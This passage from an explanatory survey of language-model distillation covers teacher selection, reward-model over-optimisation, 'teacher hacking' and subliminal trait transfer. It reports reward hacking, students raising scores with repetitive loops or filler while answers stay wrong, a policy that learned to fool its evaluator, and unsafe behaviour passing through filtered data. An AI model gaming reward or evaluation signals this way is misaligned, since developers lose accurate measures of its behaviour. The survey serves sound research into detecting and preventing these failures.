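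The 8-billion-parameter teacher also produced a gain of 4.3% after only 30 billion tokens of training, so its size was not itself the obstacle. Further training made it less useful for the benchmarks. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so at 30 billion tokens this teacher needed less than half the computation of the smaller teacher that produced the same gain. Weak teachers also helped if the student relied on them less. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, smaller and less trained than the student, produced a gain of 1.3% with $\alpha$ at 0.2.

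### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the capacity gap more systematically in pretraining. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on unseen text:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

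Here $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would reach through ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

The formula adds the teacher's own loss to a penalty for imperfect imitation. The final bracket shrinks the penalty for students that are larger or train on more text. The factors before it increase the penalty as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The rate of increase depends on the ratio of the teacher's loss to the loss the student could reach without a teacher, and it changes where $L_T/\tilde{L}_S = d_1$.

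A made-up example shows how this produces a capacity gap. Suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.4 and the imitation penalty is 0.2, so the student's loss is 2.6. A better teacher with a loss of 2.2 might raise the penalty to 0.3, which still lowers the student's loss to 2.5. If the next teacher has a loss of 2.1 but raises the penalty to 0.45, the student's loss rises to 2.55. The ideal teacher is at the point where the penalty starts to grow faster than the teacher's loss falls. Busbridge and colleagues found that the ideal teacher's loss falls as a power of the student's size, so larger students benefit from better teachers.

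They describe the capacity gap as a difference in learning capacity, which includes both what the student could represent in principle and how well training can find a good solution. In their experiments, a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found much the same on text like the training data, but on other kinds of text, smaller teachers sometimes produced better students than larger teachers with a lower loss. The teacher's loss therefore predicts the student's performance on familiar text well but its abilities elsewhere poorly.

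The formula also shows when a teacher is worth using. With enough text, ordinary pretraining always catches up with distillation. With less text, distillation is more efficient if a suitable teacher already exists or will have other uses, but training a teacher just to produce one student wastes computation.

### Compatible reasoning

The 2026 studies of on-policy distillation give the best evidence that a teacher can be unsuitable for reasons other than size. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly two models reason by comparing their most likely next tokens at each point in the student's text. If 12 of the student's top 16 tokens are also among the teacher's top 16, the overlap is 75%.

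Researchers trained a pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. One teacher was a finished Qwen3 assistant, and the other was a pretrained model they had trained further with reinforcement learning alone, so it had more in common with the student. The second teacher had a higher overlap with the student at the start and produced the better student. The overlap became similar for both teachers later in training, but the difference in results remained.

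In another experiment, the student didn't improve at all, even though its teacher reasoned in a similar way. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 family, and the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which DeepSeek had trained in the same way. The student did improve with a different teacher, which was a copy of the student after further reinforcement learning. This second teacher was slightly weaker than the 7-billion-parameter model, but the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the second teacher.

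A version of the larger model with further reinforcement learning taught the same student well, so size did not cause the failure. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the original 7-billion-parameter model had nothing new to teach the student, because it had learned the same material and only fitted it better. To test this, they took the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had gone through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher, and it lost everything it had gained. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, even though it had started out scoring slightly lower than that model.

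These experiments are strong evidence that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to a teacher's usefulness. They help less with choosing a teacher in advance, because the researchers didn't measure "new knowledge" directly. They inferred it from the models' training histories, which developers often don't know in detail.

Incompatible reasoning is easier to fix. When the student first imitated 200,000 answers from the finished Qwen3 assistant, the overlap started higher and the final results were better than with on-policy distillation alone. Zhao and colleagues had found no benefit from starting with imitation in the two cases they tested, so developers would need to try it on their own models.

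### Informative scores

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, proposed a more direct check on the teacher: whether it gives higher scores to the student's correct answers than to its wrong ones. If $\bar{A}$ is the average token score in an answer, the informativeness of the teacher's scores is

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{A}\mid\text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{A}\mid\text{incorrect}\big]$$

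For example, if correct answers average −0.2 and wrong answers −0.5, informativeness is 0.3. A negative value means training pushes the student away from its correct answers more strongly than from its wrong ones.

The researchers trained a pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 65.4 on seven tests and the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 50.2, but the larger teacher's student averaged 26.7 and the smaller teacher's student 28.1. The larger teacher's informativeness stayed negative, while the smaller one's started negative and became positive. When the student was instead a finished assistant of the same size, the larger teacher gave better results on three of four competition tests, but by more than a point on only one.

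A negative value did not stop the student from learning. The student averaged only 4.5 before training, and the two students finished at 28.1 and 28.6 in the runs where Wang and colleagues measured informativeness, which limited the size of extreme token scores. A positive value doesn't guarantee success either. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model whose student learned nothing scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that the R1 model's scores pulled the student's parameters in conflicting directions, but they haven't tested this.

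There may also be a limit to what any teacher can add through on-policy distillation. Wang and colleagues let their models attempt each problem up to 1,024 times and found that the student before distillation solved about as many problems as the distilled models. This suggests that distillation mostly made the student more likely to find solutions it could already reach, contrary to Alibaba's argument that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve.

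### Different teachers for different problems

The best teacher can vary even within one dataset. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of a set of school arithmetic problems. When trained on the easy problems, the student scored 44.0% after imitating a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 43.2% after imitating a 7-billion-parameter one. When trained on the hard problems, it scored 42.0% with the smaller teacher and 42.4% with the larger one. These differences are no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

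The researchers' explanation is that a teacher must be good at the problems and also write solutions that the student assigns high probability to. On easy problems both teachers were nearly always right, so it could matter more that the student assigned slightly higher probability to the smaller teacher's solutions. On hard problems the larger teacher was right more often, and the student also assigned higher probability to its solutions.

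The case for using both teachers is stronger. A student trained first on the smaller teacher's solutions to easy problems, then on the larger teacher's solutions to hard ones, averaged 48.5% over three runs, compared with 44.9% when trained with only the better of the two teachers. In a similar experiment, reversing the order of the teachers while keeping the order of the problems lowered the result from 48.2% to 45.1%. Cao and colleagues found smaller improvements in harder mathematics and similar ones in commonsense reasoning.

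### Skills and behaviour

All these results concern skills, mainly mathematics and reasoning. Li and colleagues did not test instruction-following, and Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to open-ended writing. Lu and Liu tested whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but their headline figures average that score with 14 others.

The capacity gap might be different for safety. A small student can easily learn the wording of a refusal, but recognising which requests to refuse may be as hard as solving a reasoning problem. Developers also can't filter a teacher's answers as easily, because a program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem but not whether a reply to a distressed user was appropriate. A stronger teacher may therefore lose the advantage of supplying more verified answers, and its mistakes are more likely to stay in the training data.

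The experiments with judges of different sizes are the nearest comparison for preferences. In them, larger judges usually helped a little or made no consistent difference. But a student trained on a judge's preferences never has to reproduce the judge's text, so those experiments don't show whether a small model can copy a large one's behaviour.

### Choosing a teacher

The evidence supports testing a few teachers on a small scale before paying for a full training run:

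1. Measure the student before training, on the skills it needs and on safety behaviour such as refusals. Give the student and the possible teachers a few worked examples of each task and compare their scores. If the teachers lead by less than about 30 points, imitation may not help. Kajitsuka and colleagues tried three puzzle tasks with smaller leads, and on one of them a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 82% to 56% or lower with every teacher. The threshold comes from a narrow set of models and tasks, so it is only a rough guide.

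2. Include a moderately sized teacher as well as the largest one available. If the student is to learn on-policy, also include a model of its own size that has had further training in the relevant skill.

3. Collect answers from each teacher to the same prompts and keep all the good ones. If one teacher supplies at least 1.3 times as many correct answers as another, start with that teacher. If the numbers are close, cost and answer length are reasonable grounds for choosing.

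4. For on-policy distillation, have the student answer a sample of prompts and compare the teachers' scores for correct and incorrect answers. Check the overlap between the models' likely next tokens too. If it is low, try a short period of imitation first.

5. Train a small version of the student with each remaining teacher, using the same number of updates and at least three random seeds. For a student with 3 billion parameters or fewer, try short solutions as well as long ones. Compare every result with the untrained student, and reject any teacher whose student gains skill but becomes less safe.

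## What happens when training pushes hard on a small copy of the teacher's judgement

Even a well-chosen teacher can produce a poor policy if training relies on a small copy of its judgement. The copy is a reward model, a student trained on the large model's labels for pairs of answers, and its judgements match the large model's on most answers but not all. The policy then trains to raise the reward model's score, which it can do by writing answers that the reward model overrates, and harder training turns up more of these answers.

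This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### A large reward model and its small copies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

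The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy's score had gone up from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score had dropped to −0.34. (The gold model is no oracle either: it scored an answer about potholes above the sponge.)

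Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward $R$ follows a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into them, and each method has its own values. The reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n that is at $d = a/(2b)$, and for reinforcement learning at

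$$d^{*} = e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^{*}) = b\,d^{*}$$

With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the reward in reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36, where $d = 2.72$ and the KL divergence is 7.4. If training continues to a divergence of 20, the reward falls to 1.12, and at about 55 the policy is no better than when it started. If a better proxy lowered $b$ to 0.4, the peak would move to a divergence of 20 and rise to 1.79.

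Larger proxies have this effect. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for proxies of every size and $b$ fell smoothly as they grew, so the turning point came later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The comparisons had to be new, since four passes over 2,000 gave no better result than one pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 did much better. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same distance.

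Gao and colleagues distinguish random noise in the proxy's scores from errors on answers unlike any it trained on. If the errors were only noise, selecting high scores would partly mean selecting lucky errors. If the noise varied as much as the true quality, half of every gain in the proxy's score would be real. Noise would therefore slow progress but not reverse it, at least if the noise were well-behaved. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, it will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

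### How much data supports how much optimisation

The 2022 experiments gave no tidy rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the policy picks among answers of random quality using $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$:

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

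The KL budget should be large enough for the policy to use all the information in the comparisons, but not so large that the policy moves further than the comparisons support. It should therefore grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.69 more KL divergence.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The peak reward followed the predicted curve closely at all three proxy sizes. The curve is very flat, since going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Collecting more labels from a large teacher is therefore a slow way to make heavy optimisation safe. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the same rule holds for a policy that keeps training.

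Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference training, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

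### Teacher hacking

A similar failure can occur when the student copies the teacher's text and token probabilities and nobody scores answers. The teacher only approximates the behaviour that developers want, so a student can keep getting closer to its teacher while getting further from that behaviour. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls this "teacher hacking".

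Detecting this requires knowing the right behaviour, so the researchers built a chain of three language models. The oracle defined correct behaviour, the teacher learned from the oracle's answers, and the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. In the main experiment, on summarising news, the teacher was T5-large and the student was the smaller T5-base. The researchers then measured how far the student was from the teacher and from the oracle.

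When the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of teacher-written answers, its distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The same pattern appeared in translation and instruction-following, and with both forward and reverse KL. Ordinary overfitting would have increased both distances on new prompts, as happened with a still smaller student and the same teacher.

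The effect disappeared when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers during training. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to variety, since a fixed set of answers shows only a small part of the teacher's behaviour and repeated passes fit the student to that part. In support, they found that using half as many prompts with two answers each, which kept the dataset the same size, left the student further from the oracle in summarisation and instruction-following but hardly affected translation. Having the student write 10% of the dataset during training was enough to stop the distance from the oracle rising, and 50% removed the effect.

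One to three passes caused no harm even on fixed data, so the risk is mainly for a developer who buys a small set of answers and reuses it many times. Developers can also watch for teacher hacking without an oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, and in these experiments teacher hacking began where the fixed-data curve left that line.

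### Whether token matching can be gamed

On-policy distillation continually uses fresh text from the student, so it should be safe from this kind of teacher hacking. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities in every context would behave exactly like the teacher, including its faults. But training measures the match only on the student's own text. Repetitive loops have already cast doubt on Thinking Machines Lab's description of reverse KL as "unhackable".

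*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share of the student's answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before on-policy distillation to 48.4% after it. One answer repeated "You are a helpful assistant." many times, and the median KL divergence between the student and teacher over that answer was 0.0004. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions of a phrase cut the divergence by a factor of 63. When given the start of one of the student's loops, the teacher continued the loop 93% of the time.

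The effect on accuracy depended on the pair of models. A pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 6.9% on nine mathematics tests both before and after learning from Qwen3-8B. After training, its responses averaged 22,395 tokens, and about two thirds never gave a final answer in the required form. Another student, whose predictions overlapped more with its teacher's, improved from 37.1% to 45.7%.

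For the first pair, Yu and colleagues also tried training on only part of the text. Training on the 20% of positions where the models disagreed most gave 14.6%, compared with 7.2% for the 60% where they agreed most. Their full method focuses on large disagreements, caps each penalty and teaches the student the teacher's likely tokens directly. It reached 20.3%, with answers a third as long. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 16.3%.

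Besides looping, a student can raise its score without improving its answer by adding filler. Wang and colleagues found that this works when training averages the token scores over an answer, because the filler dilutes the penalty. Suppose a wrong solution has 100 tokens with an average score of −0.2. Adding 300 filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.05, but the solution is still wrong. Other students learned to stop after a few safe words. Averaging creates this loophole, so a developer can close it without giving up token scores.

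The teacher can also give poor guidance after an ordinary mistake. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), after a wrong step the teacher's probability splits between continuing the error and starting to correct it. Reverse KL then gives little weight to the correction.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage comes from the objective itself. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, argue that the objective implicitly favours long, repetitive answers. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some of the lengthening to mismatched end markers, a known problem with Qwen3. Yu and colleagues' worst results came from a finished Qwen3 teacher and a pretrained Qwen3 student, so end markers may explain part of them. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that answers also grew longer and scores fell for a larger student, with 35 billion parameters.

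Several repairs work without changing the teacher. Luo and colleagues limited how far the student could move from a reference model and mixed other text into its training data, which improved mathematics results by 7.2% on average. The method in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cuts an answer short once the divergence has stayed suspiciously low, which also saves computation. Both methods were tested on mathematics. A useless answer is easy to spot there, but a fluent, agreeable reply with no substance would be harder to detect.

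### Fresh labels and direct scoring

For reward models, the most direct remedy is to query the large model again. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) compared several ways of doing this while training Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, wrote assessments of the stories and scored them out of 100.

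When Opus scored every story during training, the average score rose by 39 points. This took on the order of 100,000 scored stories, and further training made the policy's stories too similar. Using Opus directly removes the differences between the small copy's judgement and Opus's, but Opus's own errors remain. An experiment can't reveal those errors if Opus also grades the finished policy.

Ye and Benton then used Qwen3-8B itself as the judge and measured how much of the 39-point gain survived:

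| How the small judge learned from Opus | Share of the gain | Stories Opus had to score |
|---|---|---|
| It received the same grading prompt | 8% | Only those used to check progress |
| Its prompt included a rubric, revised during training | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| It trained on Opus's assessments, with modest updates | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| It trained on more assessments, with larger updates | 100% | 3 times fewer |

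The written assessments mattered as much as the fresh stories. A reward model that learned only Opus's numerical scores, from as many stories as in the last row, was over-optimised within 200 steps after every update. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment experiments. Training with the small judge recovered 39% of the gain when the judge was never updated, and all of it when the judge was trained on fresh assessments, with a tenth of the labels. Each method was run only once or twice, but the differences between methods were large.

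Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit from fresh labels. If a developer divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a new proxy for each, their formula gains an extra

$$b\,d\log k$$

In the earlier example with $b = 0.5$, one round to a divergence of 20 gave a reward of 1.12. Splitting the same distance into two equal rounds would give 2.67. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The rubric results suggest that the first assumption can fail. Revised rubrics stopped helping after the first update, and the judge agreed with Opus less than it had at the start.

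### Stopping early

Stopping at the peak takes fewer resources, but it only preserves the gains already made with the proxy. The 8% result in the table used early stopping. A KL penalty had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

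The right moment to update the judge is also hard to know in advance, since Ye and Benton's runs went wrong at different points even with identical data. In their rubric experiments, they therefore had the large model score about 100 new answers every 50 steps, and updated the judge when the average score fell by more than one standard deviation. Over-optimisation was difficult to undo, so a developer following this rule would want to keep earlier versions of the policy.

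### Larger and pooled reward models

Pooling several reward models, another common suggestion, cancels errors that differ from model to model, but models trained on the same teacher's labels are likely to share some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ye and Benton's rubric judge already pooled three prompts, and training still over-optimised against it.

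The evidence for larger reward models is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design for creative writing. The gold model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, labelled data for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies trained with DPO on fresh pairs of their own stories. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger judges that answered without reasoning were more useful than smaller ones, even at sizes above the policy's own.

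Most earlier comparisons of judge size found modest effects. One possible reason for the difference is that long training against a judge exposes weaknesses that would not show up in a short run or with a judge that has a good list of criteria.

A judge's accuracy predicted the quality of the policy it trained much less well than its size did. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold model more often at every size than judges that didn't, yet they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961 Elo (a rating based on pairwise comparisons), while the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. The latter then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had received no special training. Some partly trained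 reasoning judges also produced better policies than the fully trained, more accurate ones.

The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. A smaller check with another evaluator was inconclusive. Liu, Yu and colleagues had found the opposite in their study of reasoning judges, although one of their best-rated policies had learned to fool the evaluator.

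## What else a student picks up from its teacher

Teacher hacking comes from copying a small sample of a teacher's behaviour too closely. Even without it, a student can learn things the developer never meant to teach, because a teacher's answers reflect its style and habits as well as its knowledge. The student picks up some of these far more easily than others.

### Style without the knowledge behind it

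In early 2023, several open projects trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and reported coming close to its quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested those reports in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained students of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens of already public conversations, more than half of them from ShareGPT.

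About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the students' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the students did no better than before training, and sometimes worse. These are their scores on Natural Questions, which asks for short facts:

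| Student | Before imitation | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a short reference answer, so students that had learned ChatGPT's wordy style may have lost points for wordiness as well as for factual errors.

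The raters were responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a LLaMA model not trained on its answers also used a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT's own rate on a second attempt was 83%. GPT-4 judged 98% of that student's answers to be authoritative in tone, up from 57% before training. In one example, the student compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in a tidy list with an introduction and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. A rater without specialist knowledge would have had trouble noticing. Using GPT-4 as the rater didn't solve this problem, since its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

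Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to present what it knows. In their experiments, using a larger base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data. Imitating a teacher that knows more could even do harm by training the student to answer confidently when it can only guess.

Later reasoning models show that this conclusion was too broad. Through imitation alone, the Thinking Machines Lab student learned to solve more than half of the AIME 2024 problems, which it couldn't have done by copying only style. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), small reasoning models averaged 20.0% on AIME 2024 and 70.8% on MATH-500, compared with 6.7% and 49.8% for ordinary assistants. These averages are weaker evidence about imitation because they combine models that learned from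 a teacher with models that learned through reinforcement learning.

This is consistent with the 2023 results. Imitation had worked on a narrow task with matching data, and Gudibande and colleagues thought broad imitation might work with an enormous dataset. Distilled reasoning models use hundreds of thousands of solutions in a few fields, often checked by a program. A worked solution also contains steps that the student can reuse on other problems, whereas a fact about one film doesn't help answer a question about another. The warning still applies to general knowledge, which mathematics scores don't measure, and to any test in which a judge can mistake fluency for accuracy.

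### Judges that favour their own students

Language models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges also favour student models trained on their answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of each student on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

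To measure the bias, take two teachers, A and B. Let $w_{AA}$ be how often A's student wins when A is the judge, and $\bar{w}_A$ the average of that student's win rates under the two judges. With the same notation for B, the leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-\bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right)$$

If each student won 60% of the time before its own teacher and 40% before the other, the score would be 20%. Averaged over two benchmarks, the actual scores were:

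| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B as student | Qwen2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in both pairs that included Gemini and absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Those two may have similar preferences, but the experiment doesn't establish that. It also compares the judges only with each other, not with people, so a high score can't be used to tell which judge was wrong.

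Here too, the bias seems to be passed on mainly through style. The judges were mostly no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The smallest students produced the most bias, which Li and colleagues suspect is because small models learn mainly the surface features that recur in the data.

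A judge can favor a student even when it isn't the student's teacher. For the Mistral student, the score was still about 20% when the training data came from a model that had learned from the judge. It was 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% with older relatives. The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% after imitation but 5.2% after DPO on the teachers' preference labels.

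That last difference suggests that GPT-4's grading favoured imitation over AI feedback in Sharma and colleagues' comparison, though we can't tell by how much from these scores. Tülu 3's large gain on AlpacaEval calls for similar caution, because GPT-4o supplied most of its preference labels and another GPT-4 model grades that test. Tülu 3's gain in mathematics doesn't depend on a judge.

The bias matters most in comparisons between teachers or training methods. It does less damage when all the students share both, since it should raise their scores by similar amounts. Using a judge from another company helps, unless that judge also learned from the teacher's outputs, and companies seldom disclose whether it did. The researchers reduced a related measure of GPT-4's bias from 17.8 to 7.3 by calibrating against some human judgements. The effect on public rankings may be modest. Three Vicuna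 models, which learned from ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard where people vote.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment, which has four steps:

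1. A teacher receives an instruction to love a particular animal, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. This student answers 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

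Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a copy of itself with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues had already found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models as well as in Qwen.

The trait can be harmful. The 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning* included misaligned teachers, and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) extends the experiment to models that carry out tasks with software tools. Students still picked up unsafe behaviour from an unsafe teacher's filtered data, while students of the control teachers stayed near their starting level in tasks with several turns. The actions in the unsafe teacher's filtered data were, if anything, milder than the control's, so copying them should have made the students more cautious.

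### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains how this can happen when the teacher and student start with the same parameters. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T$, that strengthens a trait. Its outputs on unrelated inputs also change slightly, by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student now takes a small step to match those outputs, using squared error as the loss, its parameters change by

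$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step, whatever inputs it trains on. For example, suppose $p$ controls the preference for cats, and an output unrelated to cats equals $p + 2q$. If the teacher has raised $p$ by 1, that output rises by 1. Training the student to match it raises the student's $p$ by $\eta$ and its $q$ by $2\eta$, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction without any data about cats.

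If the two models started from different parameters, $p$ might have nothing to do with cats in the student. The trait would also account for only a tiny part of the difference between their outputs, which would reflect every other way the models differ.

The proof covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. In practice, the effect can survive many steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version in which a teacher network learned to classify handwritten digits while some spare outputs received no training. A student with the same starting parameters was trained only to match the spare outputs on random noise, but it still learned to classify digits.

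*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in that direction, and training on the teacher's number lists shifts the student's activations the same way. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. They also added the direction for each of 16 animals straight to the model's activations. This had no effect for four of the animals, and the student didn't learn to prefer those four either. Other models represent the same animal differently, which again suggests that the teacher and student need a common origin.

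### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that the result of the number experiment depends heavily on its settings. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The student picked up the teacher's preferences only when that set was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard introduction it had seen in training.

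Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on two points in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They observed the effect while training every parameter of a 160-million-parameter model, and found that a shared start makes it much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. In the table below, a run counts as a success if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control student did.

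| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different start and different order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest results between different models often came after such long training that the student's general language ability had begun to suffer.

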